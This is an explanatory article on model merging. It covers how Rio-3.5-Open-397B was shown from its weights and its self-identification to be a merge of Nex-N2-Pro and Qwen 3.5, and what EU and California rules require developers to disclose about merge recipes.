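The card reported large gains over Qwen 3.5. The score rose from 52.5 to 70.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, and from 9.4 to 29.2 on Apex, a hard reasoning test. Scores on three other tests fell slightly. IplanRIO compared Rio with five models, but not with Nex-N2-Pro, which Nex-AGI later identified as Rio's main ingredient.

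### The accusation and the correction

On 14 June Nex-AGI published its findings on GitHub. The post, *Rio-3.5-Open-397B ≈ 0.6 x Nex-N2_pro + 0.4 x Qwen* by 00INDEX, described Rio's weights as a direct merge of roughly 60% Nex-N2-Pro and 40% Qwen 3.5. Nex-AGI had made Nex-N2-Pro by post-training Qwen 3.5 for long programming and tool-use tasks. The alleged merge would therefore move Nex-N2-Pro about 40% of the way back to Qwen 3.5, as in the last step of WARP.

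00INDEX also accused IplanRIO of presenting Rio as an original model. That was not quite fair, because the model card had named Qwen as the base almost from the beginning, though it had not credited Nex-N2-Pro.

IplanRIO changed the card about an hour after the accusation, according to AkitaOnRails. The new text, in prefeitura-rio's *Rio-3.5-Open-397B*, acknowledges a merge of the two models and says the process also included on-policy distillation from a stronger model. IplanRIO apologised, saying it had uploaded the merged model by mistake instead of the final distilled one. It also removed many of the weight files and a benchmark image. w4yai (2026) quoted the new text on Hacker News, and another reader in the thread linked to an archived copy of the page from 13 June, before the edit.

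IplanRIO gave a similar explanation to the Brazilian news site TecMundo, as Gonçalves (2026) reported on 17 June in *Prefeitura do Rio é acusada de cópia ao lançar modelo de IA*. IplanRIO said it had chosen merging because the method gave good results with little computing power, and that it had planned to distil the merged model afterwards. It attributed the missing credit to human error.

A mistaken upload could explain why the public files contained an undistilled merge. But the distilled model would have been built on the same merge, so leaving Nex-N2-Pro off the model card would have to be a separate mistake.

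On 20 June the card still carried a promise of a corrected upload "as soon as possible". In July a user was still distributing a compressed version of the merge (tarruda, in *Rio-3.5-Open-397B-GGUF*). It is unclear whether IplanRIO ever released the distilled model.

It is also unclear whether anyone has independently reproduced Nex-AGI's analysis. AkitaOnRails found it convincing but did not repeat it, and tarruda had not verified the proportions. IplanRIO admitted the merge and identified both parent models, but the evidence for the proportions comes only from Nex-AGI, which had an interest in the result.

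### How the weights reveal a merge

Nex-AGI's test uses the same subtraction that would recover the coefficients of Ai2's merges. If Rio is a weighted average of the other two models, then for every weight

Rio − Qwen = α × (Nex − Qwen)

where α is Nex-N2-Pro's share. Suppose each model had only two weights, with Qwen at (1, 2), Nex at (3, −2) and Rio at (2.2, −0.4). Then

- Nex − Qwen = (2, −4)
- Rio − Qwen = (1.2, −2.4)

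Dividing the second line by the first gives 0.6 for both weights, so Rio is exactly 60% Nex and 40% Qwen. If IplanRIO had instead trained Qwen separately and reached weights of (2, 3), the differences from Qwen would be (1, 1). The ratios would then be 0.5 and −0.25, so no single share of Nex would fit both weights.

Real models have billions of weights, and the ratios vary slightly, so the tester finds the share that fits best across a whole tensor (a block of weights, such as one matrix in one layer):

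α = Σ (Rio − Qwen)(Nex − Qwen) / Σ (Nex − Qwen)²

In the two-weight example this is (2.4 + 9.6)/20, again 0.6. The formula gives a number for any three models of the same shape, even if none is a merge, so the tester also needs to know how well that number fits. The cosine between the two sets of differences measures the fit, and is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

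Unrelated changes to a large tensor almost always have a cosine very close to zero, typically about 0.0002 above or below zero for 16.8 million weights. Models trained separately from the same start can share some changes, but Ramé and colleagues found that two reinforcement-learning runs with the same data and reward moved the weights in nearly unrelated directions. A cosine close to 1 is therefore very hard to explain by separate training.

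### What Nex-AGI found

AkitaOnRails lists the fitted values for four parts of the network. The last column below, derived from the cosine, shows how much of Rio's difference from Qwen a merge with Nex cannot account for, as a percentage of the length of that difference.

| Part of the network | Fitted share of Nex | Cosine | Unexplained length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts (blocks used only for some tokens) | 0.571 | 0.993 | 12% |
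| Output layer | 0.574 | 0.991 | 13% |
| Attention | 0.585 | 0.986 | 17% |
| Linear attention (a cheaper form of attention) | 0.586 | 0.984 | 18% |

The cosines are thousands of times larger than chance would produce. *Rio de Janeiro's "homegrown" LLM appears to be a merge* (2026) reproduces a post in which Nex-AGI reports the same pattern in all 60 layers and says that other fine-tuned models do not fit as interpolations. That comparison shows that the test can give a negative result.

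Rounding may be why the cosines are still not exactly 1. In a common 16-bit format, the values that can be stored near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, so a merged weight usually has to be rounded to the nearest one. If Rio's weights typically differ from Qwen's by 0.0002 to 0.0003, rounding alone would give cosines of about 0.985 to 0.993, almost the same range as Nex-AGI reports. Weight differences of that size are plausible, since SFT typically changes a weight by no more than 0.002.

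Rounding is a less likely reason for all four shares being below 0.6, because errors upwards and downwards should nearly cancel over millions of weights. The share for the experts also has a reported spread of only 0.0016, so the 0.014 difference between it and the share for attention is probably real. IplanRIO may have used a share slightly below 0.6, used different shares in different parts of the network, or trained the merged model a little. Nex-AGI called the 0.6 and 0.4 recipe "exact" on social media, which is too strong. At 0.571, the experts keep about 5% less of Nex-N2-Pro's changes than they would at 0.6.

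The unexplained part also limits what Nex-AGI could conclude about training. Nex-AGI reported finding no evidence that IplanRIO had done any training, but a short period of it might have been hard to detect. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning changed the weights far less than SFT did. On-policy distillation, which also trains a model on its own answers, may make similarly small changes, but IplanRIO itself says that the uploaded model had not been distilled.

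The weights alone don't show whether Rio was made from Nex or Nex from Rio. If Rio is 60% of the way from Qwen to Nex, then someone could also produce Nex by starting at Qwen and going 67% further than Rio in the same direction. IplanRIO's admission and the name the model used for itself rule out the possibility that Nex was made from Rio.

### A model that called itself Nex

IplanRIO's service used a built-in system prompt telling the model that it was Rio. Nex-AGI removed the prompt and asked 120 questions about the model's identity. The model called itself Nex in 95 answers (79%) and named Nex-AGI in 88. It never called itself Rio. If it had done so 2.5% of the time on average, the chance of seeing no such answer in 120 would have been about 5%. Nex-AGI says the model also recited the laboratory's description of itself word for word.

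A model calling itself by another model's name is weak evidence of a merge by itself because, as AkitaOnRails points out, it can pick up the name from its training data. If IplanRIO had trained Qwen on text written by Nex-N2-Pro, the result might have called itself Nex without containing any of Nex-N2-Pro's weights. The recited description points more specifically to Nex-AGI, but it could also have come from such text. Only the comparison of weights distinguishes merging from training on another model's outputs.

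The name is still a useful clue to which parent to test. An outsider who suspects a merge has to choose candidates before subtracting any weights, and many public models may share the same architecture.

### An inherited name and inherited values

How a model describes itself is a disposition, so the Rio case is direct evidence that a merge can carry a disposition from a parent into a released model even when the model's documentation doesn't mention the merge. Someone using the original card to understand Rio's behaviour would have looked at Qwen and at IplanRIO's training, but not at Nex-AGI's training, which supplied the name.

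A model that identifies itself as Nex may not have Nex's values. Nex-AGI presumably trained its model to give its name and recite that description, and in Zhou and Rodolà's experiments trained behaviours usually outlasted the broader behaviours that came with them. The merge could therefore have weakened Nex-N2-Pro's general caution, or its willingness to admit doubt, while preserving its name.

The 79% is also hard to interpret without the same test on the parent models. If Nex-N2-Pro gives its name in every answer, the merge lowered that rate, but by less than Nex-N2-Pro's share of the merge would suggest. If it gives its name in 79% of answers, the merge didn't change the rate.

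Other dispositions could survive the merge for reasons unrelated to the name. Nex-N2-Pro began as Qwen 3.5, so the two parents probably still refuse many of the same requests, and behaviour that both parents share usually survives averaging. Rio could therefore refuse a request because of Alibaba's training while introducing itself as a product of Nex-AGI.

The model's name is also much easier to change than most of its dispositions. One sentence in the system prompt was enough to make the model present itself as Rio, but a sentence like that would probably not change whether it flatters users or invents facts.

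There is little evidence about Rio's other behaviour. tarruda found that it didn't get stuck in loops and usually reasoned in Nex-N2-Pro's terse style, apparently at less length, but sometimes switched to Qwen's. This is one user's experience with a copy compressed to about 2.5 bits per weight, which may have affected its behaviour. But it suggests that a merge can alternate between its parents' habits instead of steadily blending them.

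There is better evidence that Nex-AGI's training supplied much of the ability. On AkitaOnRails' own programming benchmark, Qwen 3.5 scored 42 out of 100 and Nex-N2-Pro scored 83. The benchmark covers only one kind of task, and its author did not test Rio, which was too large to run on a local computer. Still, given these scores, a simple explanation for the gains over Qwen that IplanRIO reported is that Rio inherited them from Nex-N2-Pro. According to Gonçalves, Nex-AGI argued that mixing Qwen back in could have made the model worse.

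Nex-AGI's evidence covered only the weights and the name. Testing for inherited values would require asking Qwen, Nex-N2-Pro and the merge the same questions about refusals, flattery and honesty, with the same system prompt or none.

### When the test works and when it fails

Rio's merge was unusually easy to identify because it had two parents, both were public, and IplanRIO combined them by something very close to plain averaging, then released the result with little or no further training. Most of the merges described earlier fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

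Suppose an outsider has Qwen at (1, 2) and Rio at (2.2, −0.4) but has never seen Nex. A parent at (3, −2) with a share of 0.6 would produce Rio exactly, but so would one at (3.4, −2.8) with a share of 0.5, or one at (2.5, −1) with a share of 0.8. Every share has a matching parent, so the outsider cannot tell from the weights that there was a merge. The same is true of Command A, Nemotron Nano 2 and the soups in Llama 3, whose parents are private.

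Training after a merge makes the fit worse, but does not quickly hide the parents. If it moves the weights in an unrelated direction, as far as the merge moved them from Qwen, the cosine falls to 0.71. If it moves them three times as far, the cosine is still 0.32, far above what chance would produce in a large tensor. The estimated share is less reliable. If training moved the merged model in the example from (2.2, −0.4) to (2.4, −0.8), the result would look exactly like an untrained merge with a share of 0.7. This could happen to some extent if the later training taught skills that Nex-N2-Pro already had.

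**Many parents.** With several public parents, a computer can fit all their shares together:

merge − start = α₁(parent 1 − start) + α₂(parent 2 − start) + …

A tester who doesn't know all the parent models may still detect the ones they know. Suppose two parents have moved equally far from their shared starting point in unrelated directions, and each has a share of 0.3 in the merge. A tester who knows only one parent would still find its correct share, but the cosine between that parent's change and the merged model's change would be only 0.71. From the low cosine, the tester can tell that something else changed the model, but not whether it was another parent or more training. If the parents are very similar, their individual shares are hard to determine because many combinations fit almost equally well.

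With DARE, another merging method, the ratio is not the same for every weight. Suppose DARE drops half of Nex's changes and doubles the rest before a merge with a share of 0.6. About half the ratios will then be 0 and the rest 1.2. They still average to a share of 0.6, but the cosine is again 0.71. The individual ratios would show the two groups, which would help distinguish DARE from later training.

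Someone could also disguise a merged model by reordering its internal units. Its behaviour would stay the same, but simple subtraction of the weights would no longer reveal the merge. The tester would first have to match the units to those of the suspected parents.

This analysis requires the model's weights, so it is impossible if a developer offers the model only through an app or an API. An outsider can still ask the model its name, or check whether its answers resemble one candidate parent's more than those of other models. A close resemblance could come from merging, from further training of that parent or from training on its outputs. Even if the model were a merge, its answers would not reveal the coefficients, so an outsider would have to rely on what the developer disclosed.

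## What disclosure rules require, and what a merge recipe would show

When outsiders cannot detect a merge from the weights, they depend on what the developer documents and whether they are allowed to read it. The European Union and California both have laws about documenting AI models, but neither requires developers to publish a merge recipe. EU regulators could ask to see much of one in confidence.

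### Documents for regulators

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026, up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025, such as Llama 3 and Command A, have until August 2027 to comply.

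According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers keep technical documentation that the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, can request for itself or for national authorities. They give a shorter set of information to companies that build products on the model, and they publish a summary of the content used for training.

The AI Act's *Annex XI* requires technical documentation to include training methods and techniques, what the model is "designed to optimise for", and "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made". The list does not mention merging. But Cohere's decision to train six specialists and merge them was plainly a key design choice, so the natural reading is that a developer must describe such a decision.

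It is much less clear that a developer must give the coefficients. The required detail depends on the model's size and risk, and it might be enough to say that the developer merged six specialists and chose the mixture by benchmark scores.

Developers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, must also describe their evaluations in detail, with results, and any adaptations of the model, "including alignment and fine-tuning". A merge that includes a safety specialist fits that description well.

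Many developers will follow the EU's code of practice, a voluntary way to show that they comply. In the code's transparency chapter, the European Commission (2025) covers the duties that apply to all general-purpose models and leaves the extra ones to a separate chapter on safety. Developers record the information in a standard *Model Documentation Form*. Four of its items matter most here:

| Item | What the developer writes | Regulators | Companies building on the model |
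|---|---|---|---|
| Model dependencies | Names of any models already on the market that it modified | Yes | Yes |
| Training process | Main stages, techniques and design choices, in about 400 words | Yes | No |
| Decision rationale | How and why it made the key choices, in about 200 words | Yes | No |
| Data provenance | Types of source, such as web crawling or user data | Yes | Yes |

The first item works well for a merge of public models. If the form had applied to Rio 3.5, IplanRIO would have had to name both Qwen 3.5 and Nex-N2-Pro, provided both were on the EU market. Cohere could write "N/A" for Command A, because it never put its specialists on the market. The same applies to the soups in Llama 3 and the checkpoints in Nemotron Nano 2. Any mention of merges like these would have to come under the training process or the rationale, which companies building on the model do not receive.

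Regulators do not receive those items automatically either. The AI Office must state a legal basis and a purpose for each request, and can ask only for what is strictly necessary. It must also protect any trade secrets it receives.

### Open models get an exemption

Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence do not have to prepare the documentation for regulators or other companies, unless the model has systemic risk. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. For most open merges, the EU therefore requires developers to describe only the model's data.

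The exemption rests on the idea that an open model is already transparent, because anyone can inspect its weights and architecture. The European Commission still requires a summary of the training data, because open weights do not necessarily reveal much about the data. The same argument applies to merging, since without the parent models, someone who downloads a merged model usually can't tell that it was merged.

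### How the Commission counts a merge

The Commission's guidelines list the "merging of model weights" among the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. They therefore treat everything a developer does after the start of the main pretraining run as part of the same model. If Cohere changed the coefficients of Command A after release, the result would not count as a new model, but Cohere would have to keep its documentation up to date.

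Someone who modifies another developer's model takes on a developer's duties only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's practical test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that trained the original model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate how much computing the original training used, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk.

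The computation needed for a merge is far below these limits. A weighted average of two models takes two multiplications and one addition per weight, so merging two models the size of Rio takes about 1.2 × 10¹² operations, about 28 billion times less than the lower limit.

The Commission's test measures computing because modifications typically involve training on additional data. Merging does not, but it can still change a model a great deal. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, mixing in a tenth of the base model removed most of the Gemma assistant's gain on ToxiGen. Under this test, a company that released such a merge would have no duty to document it.

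The computing that trained the other parent might count too. The European Commission says it counts towards a model's cumulative total, which helps decide whether the model has systemic risk. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations and then trains six specialists from it with 2 × 10²³ each. Each specialist's total is 9.2 × 10²⁴, below the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ for presuming systemic risk. If the shared pretraining counts once, a merge of all six has a total of 1.02 × 10²⁵, above the threshold.

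It is unclear whether the same counting applies to the one-third test. Even if it does, few merges would pass. Models that merge well usually share their pretraining, so only the other parent's later training would be new, and that rarely takes a third of the original model's training compute. A merge of two separately pretrained models would pass easily, but averaging such models generally produces one that doesn't work.

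The Commission treats distillation differently. It does not count the computing that trained a teacher model or a reward model towards the student's total. A developer who distils six specialists instead of merging them could therefore report a lower total, although the specialists influence the finished model either way.

The Commission describes the one-third test as forward-looking and says it may change its approach. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

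### Public rules about training data

The public summary follows a template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which is about training content. A developer who merges its own specialist models has to cover the data used to train them, but the summary would be the same whether the safety specialist had a share of 0.05 or 0.5 in the merge.

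If someone else merges two public models and counts as a developer, the summary has to cover only the data used in the modification. A plain merge uses no data, so there would be nothing to report.

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, also concerns data. It requires developers of generative AI systems to post information about their training data on their websites, including where the datasets came from, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer used synthetic data. Developers must do so again after a substantial modification, meaning an update that materially changes what the system does or how well it performs. A new merge could qualify, but the developer would only have to post information about datasets, and a new merge of existing models may not involve any new datasets.

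The European Commission links the EU's summary to copyright, because training data may include protected material. Information about datasets may serve copyright purposes well, but it is much less useful for explaining a model's dispositions.

### What developers disclose voluntarily

The best-known non-legal measure of openness has a similar gap. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Twenty of the indicators are about acquiring, processing and describing data, but none is about merging.

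Three indicators come close to covering merges. A company earns a point for each by disclosing all stages of development, explaining the learning objective or "the nature of this update" at each stage, and naming any models from which its own is derived. A merge has no learning objective, but it is an update to the model, so a strict scorer could require companies to mention it. A company could still earn all three points without disclosing any merge coefficients.

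Disclosure has also worsened. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, though partly because Wan and colleagues changed the indicators and the companies they scored. Meta's score halved, and it lost points on both development stages and learning objectives. Meta had disclosed Llama 3's checkpoint averaging in a technical report, but it published no such report for Llama 4.

On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, uploaders can list a merge's parents in its model card. Cisco (2026) argues that the publisher's name does not identify everything that went into a model, and that a graph of its sources would describe it better. A card that lists every parent supplies part of that graph, but the uploader may leave the card incomplete, as happened with Rio's original card.

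### One complete public recipe

pmahdavi, in *merged-model*, gives a good example of a full card. It describes a merge of Ai2's 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models, made with MergeKit. The metadata has the tags "mergekit" and "merge" and names four models, and the card then prints the whole configuration file. The file amounts to this formula:

merge = base + 1.0 × (Think − base) + 0.5 × (Math − base) + 0.5 × (Code − base)

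The base is Ai2's pretrained model. Ai2 trained Math and Code from that base by reinforcement learning, without SFT first. Think is the reasoning model after SFT.

The merge in pmahdavi's file uses the SFT version of the Think model, from before DPO and reinforcement learning. A comment in the file calls the result "Olmo-3-7B-Think-Math-Code", which suggests that it contains the finished Think model. The difference could matter for dispositions, because the larger Think model's safety score rose considerably between SFT and the final release.

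The coefficients add up to 2, so this isn't a weighted average. Multiplying out the brackets shows what happens to each model:

merge = Think + 0.5 × Math + 0.5 × Code − base

The recipe subtracts the base model, which someone who saw only the four names in the metadata would not guess. Suppose one weight is 0.010 in the base, 0.014 in Think, 0.012 in Math and 0.009 in Code. The merged weight is

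0.014 + 0.006 + 0.0045 − 0.010 = 0.0145

The merge keeps all of Think's change (0.004) and adds half of each of the other two. A weighted average with the same 2:1:1 proportions would use shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and give 0.01225. The average would keep only half of what SFT changed, including any effect it had on refusals. Someone who knew the proportions but not the method could not tell which of these two models they had.

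The file also specifies the number format, a 16-bit one called bfloat16. Near 0.0145, this format can store only values about 0.00006 apart. If a weight in Math differs from the base by one such step and the same weight in Code doesn't differ at all, the merged weight should differ by half a step, which rounding turns into either zero or a whole step. Reinforcement learning often changes weights very little, so this rounding could affect many of them. An exact copy of the merged model therefore requires the same format.

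With this recipe and Ai2's public models, an outsider could do several useful experiments:

- Rebuild the merge and check that it matches the published weights.
- Give the same tests of refusals, flattery and honesty to all four ingredients and the merge.
- Set the coefficient for Code to zero, to see which behaviours depend on it.
- Keep Think at 1.0 and try Math and Code at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, which makes 25 models. The one with both at zero is Think itself, so the comparison includes its own baseline.

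The four ingredients take up about 56 gigabytes in this format, and no training is necessary. Ai2 also publishes its training data, so an outsider could then search it for examples that might explain a change.

The card doesn't give a reason for choosing 0.5, and it includes no test results, selection test or list of rejected mixtures. The formula would be the same whether pmahdavi tried only 0.5, which is an obvious first guess, or chose it as the best of fifty mixtures.

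### What an outsider could learn from each disclosure

A developer can disclose some parts of a recipe without the others, and they differ greatly in value:

| What the developer discloses | What an outsider can do with it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| That it merged models | Stop treating the training data as a full explanation of behaviour | Llama 3 |
| The coefficients | Very little without the parents | Nemotron Nano 2 |
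| The parents' training data | Choose what to test, or retrain rough copies of the parents | Tülu 3's unreleased soups |
| The parents' weights | Rebuild the merge, test each parent and vary the coefficients | pmahdavi's merge |
| The selection test and rejected mixtures | See what the developer was selecting for, and what else was available | Partly, Maiti and colleagues' soups |

Coefficients are the least useful part of a merge recipe by themselves, because a parent model's influence also depends on how far its training moved the weights. For plain averages, anyone who has the parents and the merged model can calculate the coefficients. Recipes for more complicated methods need further details. DARE, for instance, drops weight changes at random, so reproducing a merge exactly also requires the random seed.

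An auditor can use information about the parents' training data to decide what to test. If one parent had trained on medical questions, for example, the auditor would know to look for the kind of harmful medical advice that survived in some of Zhou and Rodolà's merges. A short description of each parent's training would be enough for that, even if the dataset stayed private.

With the parents' weights, an outsider can run proper experiments that change only the mixture. But the weights don't show why the developer chose the mixture it did. Suppose a developer tests 20 mixtures and three of them score within 0.2 points of each other, a difference that is probably just noise. If the developer releases one of the three and another flatters users half as often, it could have released a better-behaved model that scored about as well. An outsider with the parents' weights might rediscover that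 mixture, but only the developer's records would show whether anyone had noticed it, or had measured flattery at all.

A developer could also publish each parent's scores for refusals, flattery and honesty alongside the merge's, without releasing the parents. Ai2 published this kind of comparison for ability with the two midtraining runs behind Olmo 3. Outsiders would have to trust the developer's figures, but they would learn whether the merge had changed any of these dispositions.

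### Objections to disclosure

Companies already cite trade secrecy as a reason for withholding other details. Wan and colleagues report that Anthropic called the information proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators. Google acknowledged not disclosing it for 30. For computing, Google argued that several figures together could help competitors work out its methods and help attackers reverse-engineer its models. Neither company was discussing merging, but the same reasoning would apply.

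The objection is weak against disclosing only that a merge took place, which Meta, Cohere and NVIDIA have all done without obvious harm. It is strongest for the parent models' weights, because a specialist model is expensive to train and a competitor could use it directly, but these weights are also what outsiders need most. Confidential disclosure to a regulator is a reasonable compromise, and the EU's rules already allow for it, but it would help the public only if the regulator tested the models and published something about the results.

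**Unsafe parents.** Publishing a parent model could do more damage than keeping the merge recipe secret. A mathematics specialist may have had almost no safety training, and its developer may be relying on the other parents to supply it. Zhou and Rodolà's merges with benign partners showed that a parent can be much more harmful than the merge. This is a serious argument, though none of the companies discussed here has made it publicly.

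Partial disclosure can have the same effect by accident. If a merge of two models is public, along with one parent and that parent's share a, anyone can calculate the other parent:

missing parent = (merge − a × known parent) / (1 − a)

In the two-weight example from the Rio case, Qwen was at (1, 2) with a share of 0.4, and Rio was at (2.2, −0.4). The formula gives (3, −2), which are exactly Nex's weights. Rounding makes the result less precise for real models, especially when the missing parent had a small share. Still, a developer who wants to keep an unsafe parent private should not publish the merge, the other parent and the coefficients together. Giving an approved auditor access to the parents would be safer than publication.

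A developer could argue that testing the final model is enough, because users never interact with the models it was merged from. This is largely right about priorities. A merge can behave differently from all its parents, so no recipe can replace tests of the merge itself, and a regulator with a small budget should pay for those tests first.

A merge recipe can help testers decide what to ask a model and trace the cause of any problem they find. If a new version flatters users more than the last one, the cause could be new preference data or a larger weight on a chat-specialized model in the merge. Tests of the final model can't distinguish between these causes. Correcting the effect of the data might take weeks of retraining, while adjusting the merge might take an afternoon.

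The European Commission defends its high threshold for modifiers partly by saying that it lets the vast majority of developers build on existing models without excessive regulation. Many merges come from hobbyists with no legal department, and a duty to run safety tests on every merge would probably stop some of them from sharing their work.

Publishing the recipe itself is much easier. MergeKit needs a configuration file to make the merge, so the developer only has to upload that file. pmahdavi's file has about a dozen lines, not counting comments. The developer can also record rejected mixtures by keeping their configuration files instead of their weights. At a kilobyte each, 500 files would take up half a megabyte.

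A merge recipe is useful only if the parent models still exist, so large developers have more to store. Command A's main merges had twelve specialists with 111 billion weights each, which take up about 2.7 terabytes in a 16-bit format, a trivial amount for a company that can train such models. It would be reasonable to expect a hobbyist to publish the configuration file, and a company with millions of users to keep the parent models and test them for more than ability.
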